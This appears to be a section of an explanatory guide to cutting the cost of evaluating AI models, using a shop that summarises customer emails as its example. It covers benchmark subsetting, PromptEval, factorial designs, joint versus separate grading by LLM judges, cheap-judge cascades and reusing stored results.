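Shortcuts save the most computing on tests in which a model only answers questions. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of AI agents, the best reduction it reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

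Agent tests often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with, and each task takes a long time to run. The results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and retries. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that on some tests, changing only the scaffold can substantially change which models seem best. So tasks that separate agents well with one scaffold may not separate them well with another.

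Evaluators can shorten agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%. Ndzomga (2026) tested this rule on data from eight benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. On seven of them, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the resulting ranking of agents had a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 or higher with the ranking from the full benchmark. The eighth had only four suitable tasks, too few for the rule to work. Keeping the hardest tasks instead gave an average correlation of only 0.64, because agents that fail every task can't be ranked against each other.

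### What a smaller set of emails misses

A subset that ranks systems well may not show how well they would score on the full test. If the shop keeps only emails that about half of its earlier systems got right, a system that would score 90% on ordinary emails might score 60% on these. Statistical corrections help only while new systems resemble the old ones. Ndzomga's predictions of agents' full scores from the smaller sets explained 90% of the variation in the easiest setting but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced test.

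Small sets also miss rare failures and small groups of customers. If a system reverses the customer's request in 1% of emails, a screen of 30 emails has a 74% chance of containing no such case. If wholesale buyers send 5% of the emails, about one screen in five will include none of theirs.

Choosing informative emails can make this worse, because it first removes the emails that every earlier system handled correctly, and nobody will notice if a new system fails on those. The shop should keep a separate set of emails about injuries and other serious matters and test every candidate on it, even if the results don't help rank them.

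A fixed selection of cases can also fail on new models. Balkır and colleagues chose a set of cases using models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then used it to rank three models from other companies. It ranked them perfectly on five of nine combinations of task and measure. But on both measures for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it put them in roughly the reverse order, with a tau of about −0.3. Nobody could have spotted the mistake from the scores alone. The adaptive test did much better on TruthfulQA, with taus of 0.57 and 0.87, because it adjusted the cases to each new model. These figures are rough, since three models give only three pairs to compare.

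Large jumps in ability cause a similar problem. If new agents pass nearly all the selected tasks, those tasks no longer distinguish between the agents, and Ndzomga advises going back to the full test.

### Estimating results for many prompts

The shop can save on prompt templates in much the same way. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues introduced a method called PromptEval in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. It applies item response theory to templates, giving each one a strength and each test case a difficulty:

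probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(template strength − case difficulty))

Testing one model with eight templates on 200 emails would take 1,600 summaries. PromptEval might use 400, with each template tried on 50 emails and each email tried with two templates. The program uses these results to estimate each template's strength and each email's difficulty, then predicts the missing 1,200 results. A template that happened to get difficult emails isn't penalized, because the other templates' results on those emails help the program estimate their difficulty.

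Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the spread of scores across 100 prompt templates for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. They wanted the whole spread, not just the best template, because the median shows what a typical prompt achieves and the bottom 5% matters for products whose users may write poor prompts.

PromptEval assumes that a template's advantage is the same for every case, on the scale the formula uses. If a template helps with refund emails but causes errors in emails about damage, the predictions for both will be inaccurate. The method's main tests used answers that a script can check, so its accuracy on summaries is less certain.

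Later methods estimate more of the missing results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* describes some that predict a model's scores on whole tests it hasn't been given, and others that share information between languages. These methods depend on past relationships between tests still holding for new models, so the survey recommends checking the methods on models that weren't used to build them.

### Changing one thing at a time

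The results for Llama and Qwen showed that a template that helps one model can hurt another. Changing only the model or only the template at each step can therefore miss the best combination. Suppose two models would get these shares of summaries right:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 74% |
| Model B | 76% | 88% |

The shop starts with model A and template 1. Switching to template 2 lowers the score to 74%, so the shop goes back to template 1. Switching to model B lowers the score to 76%, so the shop keeps model A. The shop never tries model B with template 2, which would have scored 88%.

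Such cases are probably common. Maia Polo and colleagues cite earlier research in which the scores of different templates correlated only weakly between models.

A factorial design tests every combination, on fewer emails each if necessary. If the shop is limited to 200 summaries, it can run all four combinations on 50 emails each, then use all 200 summaries both to compare the models and to compare the templates. If it tests only three combinations, on about 67 emails each, each comparison uses only two thirds of the summaries. The factorial design therefore reveals the best combination and measures the average effects of model and template more precisely. For the same reason, the quick screen should include all 40 systems, even if each gets only 30 emails.

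### Grading all criteria in one call

Asking the judge for all six grades at once cuts the number of calls much more than it cuts the bill. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three language-model judges and found that grading separately took 4.9 times as many calls as grading together but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost was for the text the judges wrote, including their reasoning, and they wrote much of it either way. Two of the three providers also charged less for the instructions repeated in every call. At these ratios, one call per summary would reduce the shop's $1,152 bill to between about $630 and $940.

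*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much the grades affect one another by comparing separate and joint grading on HealthBench. For the judge Qwen3-32B, 89% of individual verdicts matched, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Each conversation has ten criteria, so one changed verdict is enough to prevent a full match. When the judges repeated a test unchanged, they gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time, so the changes weren't random noise.

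The more criteria the judge graded at once, the more its grades differed from those it gave when grading each criterion separately. On answers to scientific questions, which the judge graded from 0 to 4, the average difference was 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. In one example, a smaller judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it graded them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it graded them together. Reordering the criteria could also change a verdict.

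Separate grades aren't necessarily more accurate, though. With GPT-4.1's verdicts as the standard, Qwen3-32B was slightly more accurate with separate calls (83.0% against 81.5%), but two smaller judges were more accurate with joint calls. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so these results don't establish which method is more accurate.

For the quick screen, the shop can safely grade all the qualities in one call, or ask for one overall grade. It should use separate calls when it needs to know which quality to improve. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, warns that when a judge's impression of one quality affects its other grades, students get a distorted picture of their strengths and weaknesses. A developer using such grades could fix the wrong fault.

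### Running cheap checks first

A script can reject summaries that are empty, too long or in the wrong language, at almost no cost. If it rejects a tenth of the shop's 24,000 summaries, the judge makes 28,800 fewer judgements. The shop must still count the rejected summaries as failures. If 10% of a system's summaries are broken and 80% of the rest are good, its true success rate is 72%, but averaging only the summaries that reached the judge would give 80%.

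The shop can also use a cheap judge first and pass only its uncertain verdicts to an expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with JEV, the decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. On six of nine sets of human-graded texts, the combination matched the best language-model judge at 10 to 59% of the cost. On two others, almost every verdict went to the expensive judge, and on the last, JEV alone was good enough. The researchers chose the cut-off for uncertainty after seeing the results, so a shop would probably do somewhat worse.

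This arrangement hardly improves accuracy, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Even with the best cut-offs, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. The cheap judge's confident mistakes never reach the expensive one, so people should still check a random sample of the cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts.

### Reusing stored outputs

One way to cut the cost is to reuse outputs that somebody has already paid for. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same test, because most published results give only an overall score. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined, but gives no calculation to support this. Reuse also has the advantage of discarding no information.

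Publishing detailed results also makes the other shortcuts possible. Ndzomga could study smaller agent tests only because two leaderboards had published the result of every agent on every task. Ndzomga asks all leaderboards to release one plain file with a row for each attempt, listing the agent, task, model, scaffold, date and outcome. Every Eval Ever, the project that collects evaluation results, offers a shared format and tools for converting existing records to it.

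Public results can help the shop decide which models to try, but they can't replace tests on its own emails. The shop's archive of past summaries is more useful. When the shop considers a new template, it can compare the new summaries with stored summaries of the same emails and pay only for the new ones. If a provider hosts the model, the shop should first regenerate a few of the old summaries to check whether the model has changed without notice.
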